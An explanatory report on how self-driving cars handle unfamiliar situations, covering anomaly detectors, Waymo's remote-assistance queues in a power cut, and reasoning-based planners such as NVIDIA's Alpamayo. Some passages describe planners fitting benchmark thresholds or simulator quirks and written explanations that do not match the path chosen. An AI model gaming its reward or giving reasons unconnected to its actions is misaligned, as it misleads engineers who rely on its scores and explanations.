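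The third method compares the software's predictions with what happens next. An engineer can score an event of probability *p* as −log₂ *p*, so a one-in-two event scores 1 and a one-in-a-thousand event scores about 10. A patrol car swerving into the gap would probably score highly, but by then the Waymo had already tried to pass. The drivers at the front might have provided an earlier warning if the software had predicted that they would overtake.

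In 2021, Robin Chan and colleagues tested some of these methods on SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark of road photographs containing objects the networks had not learned to classify. They set each detector to flag 95% of the pixels in those objects, then counted how many ordinary pixels it also flagged.

| Method | False alarms, strange objects anywhere in the picture | False alarms, obstacles on the road |
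|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between networks | 91% | 77% |
| Distance from training data | 87% | 13% |
| Training a network to be unsure about unrelated objects | 15% | 1% |

Measuring disagreement between networks worked badly, possibly because networks also disagree about ordinary things such as the blurred edge of a distant tree. The best method in the table came partly from the benchmark's creators, but others have since improved on it. In 2023, Nazir Nayal and colleagues reported a false-alarm rate of about 5% on the harder test. All these figures are for detecting strange objects in still pictures. A traffic break contains only ordinary vehicles, so a detector could score perfectly on this benchmark and still miss one. A model that reasons in words might be better at recognising what the vehicles are doing.

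Even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it checks the scene once a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 1,000, or 3.6 times an hour. If the car meets an unfamiliar situation once in 100 hours, it will have about 360 false alarms for each real one. Requiring the alarm to last for several seconds would remove many false alarms but delay the response.

The car's first response to an alarm therefore has to cause little disruption. Passengers would hardly notice if the car slowed by five miles an hour a few times an hour, but stopping in its lane that often would be unbearable and dangerous. If all 3,000 cars in a fleet asked a person about every false alarm, they would send 10,800 questions an hour, or one every 23 seconds to each of Waymo's 70 remote workers.

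### Is stopping always safe?

Companies often treat stopping as the safe choice when nothing else works. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that if nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Stopping is usually better than continuing blindly, because a stopped vehicle can't run into anyone, but the vehicle has to move to reach a better place to stop.

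On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi stopped at first, then dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Cruise said in a recall filing the next month that its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull the car over.

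Pulling over is a reasonable response to a scraped door, because it clears the lane. After this crash, though, the car should have stayed where it was, because a person had been in front of it a moment earlier. Unless its sensors could locate her, it had to assume that she was still close enough to hurt. To do this, a car has to remember people it can no longer detect, as it would to keep waiting for a police officer hidden behind a truck. Waymo told the same Senate inquiry that its cars also pull over when they detect a collision, whether or not a person has confirmed it. Any car programmed to pull over after a collision needs an exception for when someone may be underneath it.

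A stationary car can also cause harm without touching anyone. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. As the crowd left, Waymo's cars blocked junctions and delayed some people for more than three hours, according to *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026). More than 30 of the cars were stuck in the only parking area for the show, KQED reports. According to The Next Web (2026), Waymo blamed severe congestion and unplanned road closures, and told Business Insider that some cars had run out of charge while idling. Crews had to tow them away.

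The congestion would have trapped human drivers too, and these accounts don't establish how much of the delay Waymo caused. But they show that the longer a car waits, the less able it may be to leave. Suppose its computers, sensors and air conditioning use 3 kilowatts and its battery has 9 kilowatt-hours left. The battery would be empty after three hours, so the car has to set off for a charger sooner or call for help while it can still move. Waymo also knew the date and place of the fireworks, so it could have kept most of its cars away.

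One car that night did not wait long enough. At a junction with stop signs, a Waymo drove over a burning firework while its passenger, Rose Peterson, recorded a video, The Next Web reports. NBC Palm Springs' *Waymo Robotaxis Face New Scrutiny After Fourth of July Incidents* (2026) reports a passenger's account that the car did not appear to slow down or react. Waymo said that nobody was hurt. A car at a stop sign could have waited another minute with very little inconvenience, even if its software could not identify the burning object.

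### How remote assistance works

A car that can't determine whether to wait or continue can send a question to a person. Waymo's system passes each question to an available worker with the right training. The questions range from whether the car is clean to which path it should take round an obstacle. The worker answers or suggests a path, then moves on to another car. Waymo says the software resolves most questions before a worker replies. A specialised American team handles crashes and conversations with the police.

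Remote assistance differs from remote driving, in which a person steers the car remotely. Waymo does not use remote driving, although it has a tool that lets staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. By February 2026, it had used this tool only in training. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on a US Senate inquiry into seven companies, states that Tesla lets its remote workers drive a car at up to 10 mph.

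The inquiry paid much attention to network delay. Waymo's messages typically take 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and the company's American centres, and 250 milliseconds between a car and the Philippines, where about half its remote workers are. Motional's messages take 300 milliseconds from the car to the worker and 80 milliseconds from the worker to the car. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds.

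A car going 30 miles an hour travels 3.4 metres during a network delay of 250 milliseconds. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Network delay matters less when a person is only giving the car advice, because the person takes far longer to respond than the network does. Waymo puts the average time from question to answer at "a matter of seconds". A car at that speed travels 67 metres in five seconds, so remote advice is mainly useful to a car that is moving slowly or has already stopped.

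Remote workers can also give wrong advice. All seven companies told the inquiry that their software would ignore dangerous suggestions, but the Waymo car that passed the Austin school bus in January had acted on a remote worker's wrong answer. Software can reject a path that leads into a wall because the car's sensors detect the wall, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer to a question it could not resolve itself.

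None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars request remote assistance. Without that number, outsiders cannot estimate how close a company's remote staff are to being overwhelmed. Markey (2026) asked NHTSA in March to investigate, while accepting that remote assistance may be a valuable safeguard.

### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights, which its cars treat as four-way stops. The cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But they sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that they could go, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its fleet was much smaller.

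Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours of the outage. At about 5 p.m., the number of questions from the cars rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions with unlit signals until somebody replied. The sun sets just before five there in late December, so darkness may have made the signals harder to recognise, though Waymo gives no reason for the timing. It suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m.

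To see how a queue like this forms, suppose 400 cars are driving in the area and 20 workers are free to help them. Each answer takes 30 seconds, so the workers can give 40 a minute.

| Each car asks after driving for | Questions a minute at first | Typical wait | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 20 | about 30 seconds | about 10 |
| 5 minutes | 80 | 5 minutes | 200 |

In the second row, questions arrive twice as fast as the workers can answer them, so the queue grows. It stops growing only when half the cars are waiting, because a waiting car sends no new questions. The calculation leaves out the traffic jams that 200 stationary cars would cause, and those jams could lead to more questions.

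Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 long stops, which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo says that some of these stops had other causes, including ordinary congestion, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on. Even if all of them happened at dark signals, most crossings of dark signals did not involve a long stop.

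Some of the stops caused serious trouble. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way, and a fire crew whose route another Waymo blocked. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Most reports from the public came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. The agency cautions that city staff don't keep these records to measure Waymo's effects, which are hard to separate from the power cut's.

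Waymo called the circumstances a "novel challenge". Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes an expert at George Mason University who disagreed: "This is not an edge case. California loses power all the time." She is right about power cuts, but Waymo seems to have missed an interaction between two things it had planned for, dark traffic signals and requests for confirmation. A competent team could have found it by multiplying the number of cars by the number of confirmation requests each would send.

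The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send questions less often. Both should help in the next power cut. An earthquake or a failed phone network could cause a surge of different questions, which an alert for increases in questions of any kind would also detect.

Under rules California adopted in April 2026, companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). When emergency officials close an area, companies must also order their cars out within two minutes of receiving the message. The first requirement addresses the 53-minute call. Neither sets a time limit for answering the cars' own questions, and a car stuck in a queue for advice may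 be unable to obey an order to leave.

The state will also collect reports of immobilised vehicles, including how long each was stopped and whether several of a company's cars stopped at once. But a stop counts only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. By Waymo's figures, fewer than 64 of the 1,593 stops in December would have qualified, so regulators would learn little from these reports about cars that block a junction for ten minutes and then drive on.

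### Choosing between slowing, stopping, continuing and asking

Marron and colleagues don't specify when the car should switch from one reaction to another. The choice depends mainly on whether the danger comes from moving or from staying still, and on how quickly it is growing.

Slowing down is the right first response to most things the software can't interpret, because it gives the sensors more time and leaves the other options open. The car should slow gently if someone is close behind. Slowing is wrong when the danger is approaching from behind or the car is on a railway crossing.

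The car should stop and stay put when its next movement could hurt somebody, for example when a person has disappeared from view beside it or an officer is holding traffic back. It should do the same when it reaches water of unknown depth. If it has a choice of where to stop, it should leave room for an ambulance. If somebody may be underneath it, it should stay still even in a bad place.

The car should continue when staying where it is would do more harm and the software can check that the way ahead is clear. It doesn't have to understand the whole situation. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, it needs to determine who arrived first and whether anyone is crossing, but not why the lights failed.

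Asking is right when a person is likely to know better than the car and can answer before the delay does more harm than a mistake would. Suppose that *p* is the chance that the car's own choice is wrong, *H* the cost of that mistake, and *q* the share of such mistakes that a remote worker would catch. If each minute of waiting costs *c* and the answer takes *w* minutes, the car should ask when

*pqH* > *cw*

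If a car at a junction where the traffic lights are out has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that costs $100,000, and a worker would catch 90% of such mistakes, asking the worker saves an average of $90 before counting the cost of the delay. The car should ask on a quiet street, where waiting costs $20 a minute and the answer takes 15 seconds, because the delay costs only $5. On a jammed street, where waiting costs $60 a minute and the answer takes five minutes, the delay would cost $300, so the car should treat the junction as a four-way stop and go when it is clear.

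To make this comparison, the software needs an estimate of the queue before the car joins it. The operations centre could send that estimate to every car. Engineers also have to decide what the car does if no answer comes. Waiting indefinitely may be acceptable in a parking bay, but a car in front of a fire station needs a time limit and a safe way to move.

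## Learned driving models and unfamiliar situations

Engineers can decide in advance when a car should stop, continue or ask for help, but only in situations they have thought of. Developers of learned planners hope that a network trained on enough driving will also respond sensibly to situations nobody thought of. A person who has learned not to drive into deep water would probably also stop at a road covered in wet concrete, because the same principle applies. A network that stops for floods may have learned that principle or only what floods look like, and testing it on more floods can't show which.

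### Why copying drivers is not enough

Rare events have little influence on a planner that learns by copying recorded drivers, a method called imitation learning. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of 6.4 million miles of Waymo driving records for unusual situations. Software picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total.

Suppose a planner's errors are ten times as large in these rare scenes as in ordinary ones. Eliminating the errors in rare scenes would lower its average error by only about 0.3%, so making ordinary driving 1% more accurate would lower the average more. Engineers can show the network rare scenes more often, but it may then memorise those particular scenes. Adding more data of the usual kind eventually improves the planner very little. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA reports that going from 500,000 to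 2 million video clips, without training for longer, reduced a planner's error only from 0.880 to 0.874 metres.

Small mistakes can also build up, because each decision affects what the car encounters next. Good drivers seldom drift out of their lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to get back into it. A planner that makes ten decisions a second, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake each time, averages 0.06 bad decisions in a one-minute drive if it recovers at once. If a mistake takes the car into scenes unlike its training data, and every later decision is bad, the average is about 18. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the errors of a system trained by imitation can grow with the square of the length of the task.

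### Learning from simulated driving

In reinforcement learning, a planner learns from rewards in a simulator, so its training includes the consequences of its own mistakes. Engineers can also repeat a rare event thousands of times. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that such training improved the simulated driving of its Alpamayo 2 Edge model by 48.9%. NVIDIA made this measurement itself, and a planner can learn a simulator's quirks as well as better driving.

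The planner also learns only what the reward measures. Suppose the reward penalises collisions, discomfort and delay. On a flooded street with no other vehicles, continuing to drive gets the highest reward, unless the simulator models what deep water does to a car and the reward accounts for it. Engineers could add a term for water, but they would have to think of it first. They would then be listing situations in the reward, which they had hoped to avoid.

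The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that reward-based training can raise a planner's benchmark scores by fitting it to the metric's thresholds.

### Training a model to write its reasons

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes a short explanation and then outputs a path. NVIDIA launched a family of these models, Alpamayo, in January 2026. According to IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026), the models can "think through novel or rare scenarios step by step". NVIDIA had already described how it trained an early version, Alpamayo-R1.

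NVIDIA's driving model started from a vision-language model trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video. NVIDIA first trained this model to output a path of 64 points, one every tenth of a second, each with an acceleration and a curvature. When the car is driving, a smaller network produces the path from the images and the explanation.

The next stage used 700,000 clips with written reasons. Human labellers watched the two seconds before a driver's decision and noted what might have caused it. They then watched the following six seconds, chose the decision from a fixed list of 15, and wrote a sentence connecting the cause to the decision. This order stops them from citing something the driver couldn't yet have seen. NVIDIA used large models such as GPT-5 to produce labels in bulk, but considers human-checked labels essential for about a tenth of the data.

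Labellers can name any cause, so an explanation could mention a wall of water. The decisions are more limited, and include a U-turn but not reversing away from danger.

In the last stage, the model produces several explanations and paths for the same scene, and an algorithm compares their rewards. If three attempts earn 6, 4 and 2, the average is 4, so the algorithm makes the first more likely and the third less likely. The reward has three parts:

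- a grade from 0 to 5, from another large model, for how well the explanation matches the label
- one point if the path does what the explanation describes, and none if it doesn't or if software can't match the explanation to a known decision
- a score for the path, which counts collisions, jerk and distance from the recorded driver's path.

NVIDIA added the parts one at a time.

| Training | Distance from recorded path | Grade for reasons | Agreement of reasons and path (0–1) | Close encounters |
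|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With a reward for reasons | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With a reward for agreement too | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With a reward for safety too | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The second row shows the measured effect of leaving something important out of a reward. The model learned to write better explanations, but its paths followed them less often. NVIDIA corrected this because it was already measuring how well the two agreed. A developer who measured only the quality of the explanations would have seen only an improvement.

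### NVIDIA's results on difficult driving

NVIDIA compared three versions of a small model on difficult clips that it had kept out of the training data. Each version predicted six paths, and NVIDIA scored each version on the path closest to what the driver did.

| Trained to output | Average distance from the recorded path |
|---|---|
| A path only | 0.994 m |
| A manoeuvre label and a path | 0.928 m |
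| Reasons and a path | 0.868 m |

The model that wrote reasons was about 12% more accurate than the path-only baseline in harder driving, and about 5% more accurate in ordinary driving. But a short label such as "steer left", with no reason attached, produced about half of the improvement. These figures count only the best of six attempts, which is a lenient test because a car can follow only one path.

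NVIDIA then let the models drive in 75 difficult scenes in its simulator, AlpaSim. The model with reasons left the road in 11% of scenes, and the model without them in 17%. They had close encounters with other road users in 3% and 4% of scenes respectively, a difference of about one scene and well within the margins of error NVIDIA gives. The other vehicles and pedestrians followed their recorded paths, so they did not react to the car. NVIDIA also reports that a test vehicle drove through city traffic without human intervention, but does not give the mileage.

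Writing the reasons took 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model needed for each path. Alpamayo 2 Edge, which NVIDIA released in November 2026, is small enough to run in a car and takes 160 to 190 milliseconds. It saves computing power in routine driving by writing reasons only when they are needed, so it must recognise which scenes aren't routine before it has reasoned about them.

### Waymo's dataset of rare events

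Researchers outside NVIDIA can compare planners on a public dataset that Waymo built from its search for unusual driving. It has 4,021 clips in eleven groups, including construction, cyclists, debris, special vehicles and vehicles cutting in. Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* shows a flock of birds, a deer at night and a car coming the wrong way at 70 mph. The search criteria also covered flooded roads, road closures and people in uniform directing traffic. These kinds of situation led to Waymo's recalls in 2026, so having examples of a situation evidently doesn't guarantee that a company's cars will handle it.

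To score a clip, human raters find the moment when the car has to make a decision. Software generates up to 64 paths and narrows them to about a dozen. The raters pick three of these, including at least one good one. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency, and they deduct more when a path has several faults.

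A planner's own path then earns points by resembling one of the three. At 25 miles an hour or more, it may be up to 1 metre to the side of a rated path and 4 metres ahead or behind after three seconds, and up to 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. The margins shrink at lower speeds. Within them, the planner receives the rated path's full score, *s*. Outside them, it receives

*s* × 0.1^(*m* − 1)

where *m* is the deviation divided by the permitted margin. A planner that is 1.2 metres to the side of a perfect path after three seconds earns 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. If it is within the margin after five seconds, it earns 10 there, and the average is about 8.2. No path scores below 4.

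This method accepts several good responses, which is better than measuring the distance from what one driver did. But it still measures resemblance to the rated paths, not outcomes. A path 90 centimetres from a perfect one gets full marks even if the difference makes the car hit a cyclist. A good response that differs from all three rated paths can score as low as 4, which is a serious drawback in a test of unusual situations. Because 4 is also the minimum score, a planner that made a disastrous choice in one scene out of 100 would lose only about 0.04 points from an average of 8.1.

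### The latest scores

Waymo's *Challenges* states that the company is not running a formal competition in 2026 but still accepts entries. Waymo scores them against hidden ratings, so developers can't score their own entries. It ranks entries by their average score across the eleven groups.

| Planner | What it writes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, adapted by university researchers (October 2026) | Reasons | 8.135 |
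| GGDriver (November 2026) | Nothing | 8.110 |
| DriveMA (May 2026) | A manoeuvre | 8.079 |
| Poutine (2025 competition winner) | Reasons | 7.99 |

The top score comes from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026). The second-highest comes from *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a planner that uses no language. The planner proposes 64 paths, examines the parts of the camera images that each path would cross, and ranks the paths by what it finds there. It learned from recorded driving and from the raters' scores.

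The top two planners are 0.025 points apart, which is less than a planner's score would drop if it made one disastrous choice in 100 scenes. These scores therefore can't establish that writing reasons makes a planner better at rare events, and they show that a planner can do nearly as well without it. *DriveMA* (2026) reports 7.25 for its smaller model on the especially challenging scenes that Waymo selected by hand, compared with 8.06 overall.

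The leading planners may also be close to the highest score imitation can achieve on this measure. *Poutine* (2025) reports that the recorded driving scored 8.13 on a different set of the clips. That set seems easier, since an early version of Poutine scored 8.12 on it and 7.91 on the hidden set.

Most of this evidence comes from rare situations that somebody had already named. The training clips come from the same eleven groups as the test clips, so a planner that handles a deer at night may have learned from other animals. A stricter test would remove every animal from the training data and then show the planner a deer. The closest result comes from a version of Poutine trained only on CoVLA, a set of mostly ordinary driving recorded in Japan. It scored 7.74 on Waymo's rare events, compared with 8.12 for the version trained on both CoVLA and Waymo's data. This is good evidence that much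 of what a model learns from ordinary driving carries over to unusual scenes. However, the underlying language model had already learned from a vast amount of text and images, which probably included deer.

### Giving the planner the traffic code

Developers can also supply the rule or principle as text. In 2024, Boyi Li and colleagues published LLaDA, which combines a language model with the local driver's handbook. When something unexpected happens, the software finds the relevant passages and revises the car's plan to comply with them. In the researchers' tests, people found its advice useful, and its revised plans outperformed those of ordinary planners on recorded driving. That year, Tianhui Cai and colleagues described a similar system in *Driving with Regulation* that separates mandatory rules from safety guidelines and assesses each possible action against both. They tested it on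 invented and recorded cases.

Both systems depend on an accurate description of the scene. On Interstate 280, software that described the traffic break as "slow vehicles ahead" would have looked up the rules on overtaking. Language models also have trouble with some of the rules. In 2025, Maolin Wei and colleagues gave several models a driving-knowledge test called DriveQA. The models did well on basic rules but were clearly weaker on numerical questions and complicated right-of-way cases. Newer models may do better, but passing a written test would not prove that a car using the model will follow the rules on the road.

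*Language2Drive* (2026) has a better design for testing whether words affect driving. It gives a model the same recorded scene twice, with opposite instructions about whether to stop or how fast to go. Nothing else changes, so a model that ignores the text will produce the same path both times. The test on Waymo's rare events has 241 such pairs.

The instruction "stop" names the action, though, whereas a model given a principle has to work out the action from the facts. To test whether it can, researchers could keep the wording constant and change the relevant fact. A model told not to enter water of unknown depth should continue through a puddle if the lane markings are visible beneath it, and stop if the water hides them. Researchers could then replace the water with wet concrete and give the model a more general instruction, such as not to drive onto a surface that might not support the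 car.

### Do the written reasons steer the car?

A model might write a sensible explanation but choose its path for some other reason. Engineers would then learn little from the explanation, and a principle stated in it might have no effect on the driving.

Seo and Joa tested this on Alpamayo 1.5 by changing how strongly the text influences the path. The model builds its path in several small steps, starting from random noise. At each step, the researchers calculated the change the model would make with the explanation, *r*, and without it, *u*. They then applied

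*u* + *w*(*r* − *u*)

With *w* = 1, the model works as NVIDIA designed it. With *w* = 0, the explanation has no influence. Each setting was tested on 300 scenes in AlpaSim, and a scene counted as passed if the car stayed on the road and caused no collision.

| Influence of the explanation | Scenes passed | Collisions the car caused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 243 | 21 |
| Half | 254 | 10 |
| Normal | 252 | 13 |
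| Adjusted at each step by a trained controller | 262 | 7 |

The explanation affects the path and on balance helps, but the effect is modest. Without it, the car still passed 243 scenes, nine fewer than normal, and some of that difference could be chance because each scene was run only once. In a separate comparison with recorded driving, removing the explanation brought the paths slightly closer to what the drivers did.

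The explanation's influence can also make the driving worse. In one scene, the explanation called for a lane change that wasn't possible on that road, and the unmodified model followed it off the recorded path. Seo and Joa cite research in which fewer than half of a driving model's explanations matched the scene. Their controller reduces this harm by giving less weight to explanations that are likely to mislead. Researchers have to train it on scenes where they know what the driver did, so it may be least reliable in unfamiliar scenes.

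NVIDIA addressed this by rewarding its model when its reasons agreed with its path. DriveMA similarly trains its model to follow the manoeuvre it states. Agreement makes an explanation a better guide to what the car will do next, but the explanation can still be false. A car that consistently acts on a misreading of the scene would still get a perfect score for agreement.

### Surprises that the simulator leaves out

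AlpaSim reconstructs scenes from real drives, so it contains only events that a car has recorded and any changes engineers make to them. Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis* reports that NVIDIA also offers OmniDreams, a world model that generates rare scenes for training. Generated scenes can combine familiar things in ways no car has encountered, such as a canoe sliding off a trailer in fog. But a developer would be unlikely to have generated a scene with a traffic cone on the car's bonnet before protesters put one there.

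Developers can reasonably argue that the simulator doesn't need to contain every surprise if the model learns a general response from the ones it does contain. They can check this by excluding whole kinds of event from training, as with the deer, and then testing the model on them. A high score on new examples of familiar events isn't evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar ones.

### A separate checker

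Even a good general response is hard to verify. An engineer can read the rule "stay stopped until released", find its exceptions and test each one, but a learned planner has no written rule to inspect, and retraining it to fix one behaviour may change others. NVIDIA argues that the reasons a model writes out help engineers find out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of path. This is useful after an incident only if those reasons influenced the path.

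Another answer is to let the learned planner propose a path and have separate software accept or reject it. Aircraft and industrial engineers have long paired a complex controller with a simpler one they can verify. Waymo has a validation layer of this kind, though that layer also relies on AI.

In 2020, Christian Pek and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published a version for cars with a formal guarantee. Their checker works out everywhere other road users could legally go. It accepts a new path only if the car could follow it and then reach a safe state without entering any of those places. Otherwise the car carries out the last safe fallback. On recordings of critical city traffic, the car took only safe paths, even when its planner ignored all other road users.

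With such a checker, engineers don't have to verify the whole network to rule out certain collisions. The guarantee depends on other people obeying the law and on the car detecting them. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 miles and the checker misses 1% of these paths. If the planner and checker fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once in a million miles. If half of the dangerous paths come from a perception error that also makes the checker miss them, one gets through about every 20,000 miles. Giving the checker separate sensors or perception software would reduce this problem but add expense.

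A checker can also reject the right response to an unfamiliar situation. Xu and colleagues point out that a car may reasonably drive partly off the road in an emergency, although common automated scores penalise this heavily. A checker that forbids leaving the road would block a swerve onto an empty verge to avoid a fallen scooter. A checker that permits any path clear of obstacles would allow the swerve, but it would also let the car drive into a flood.
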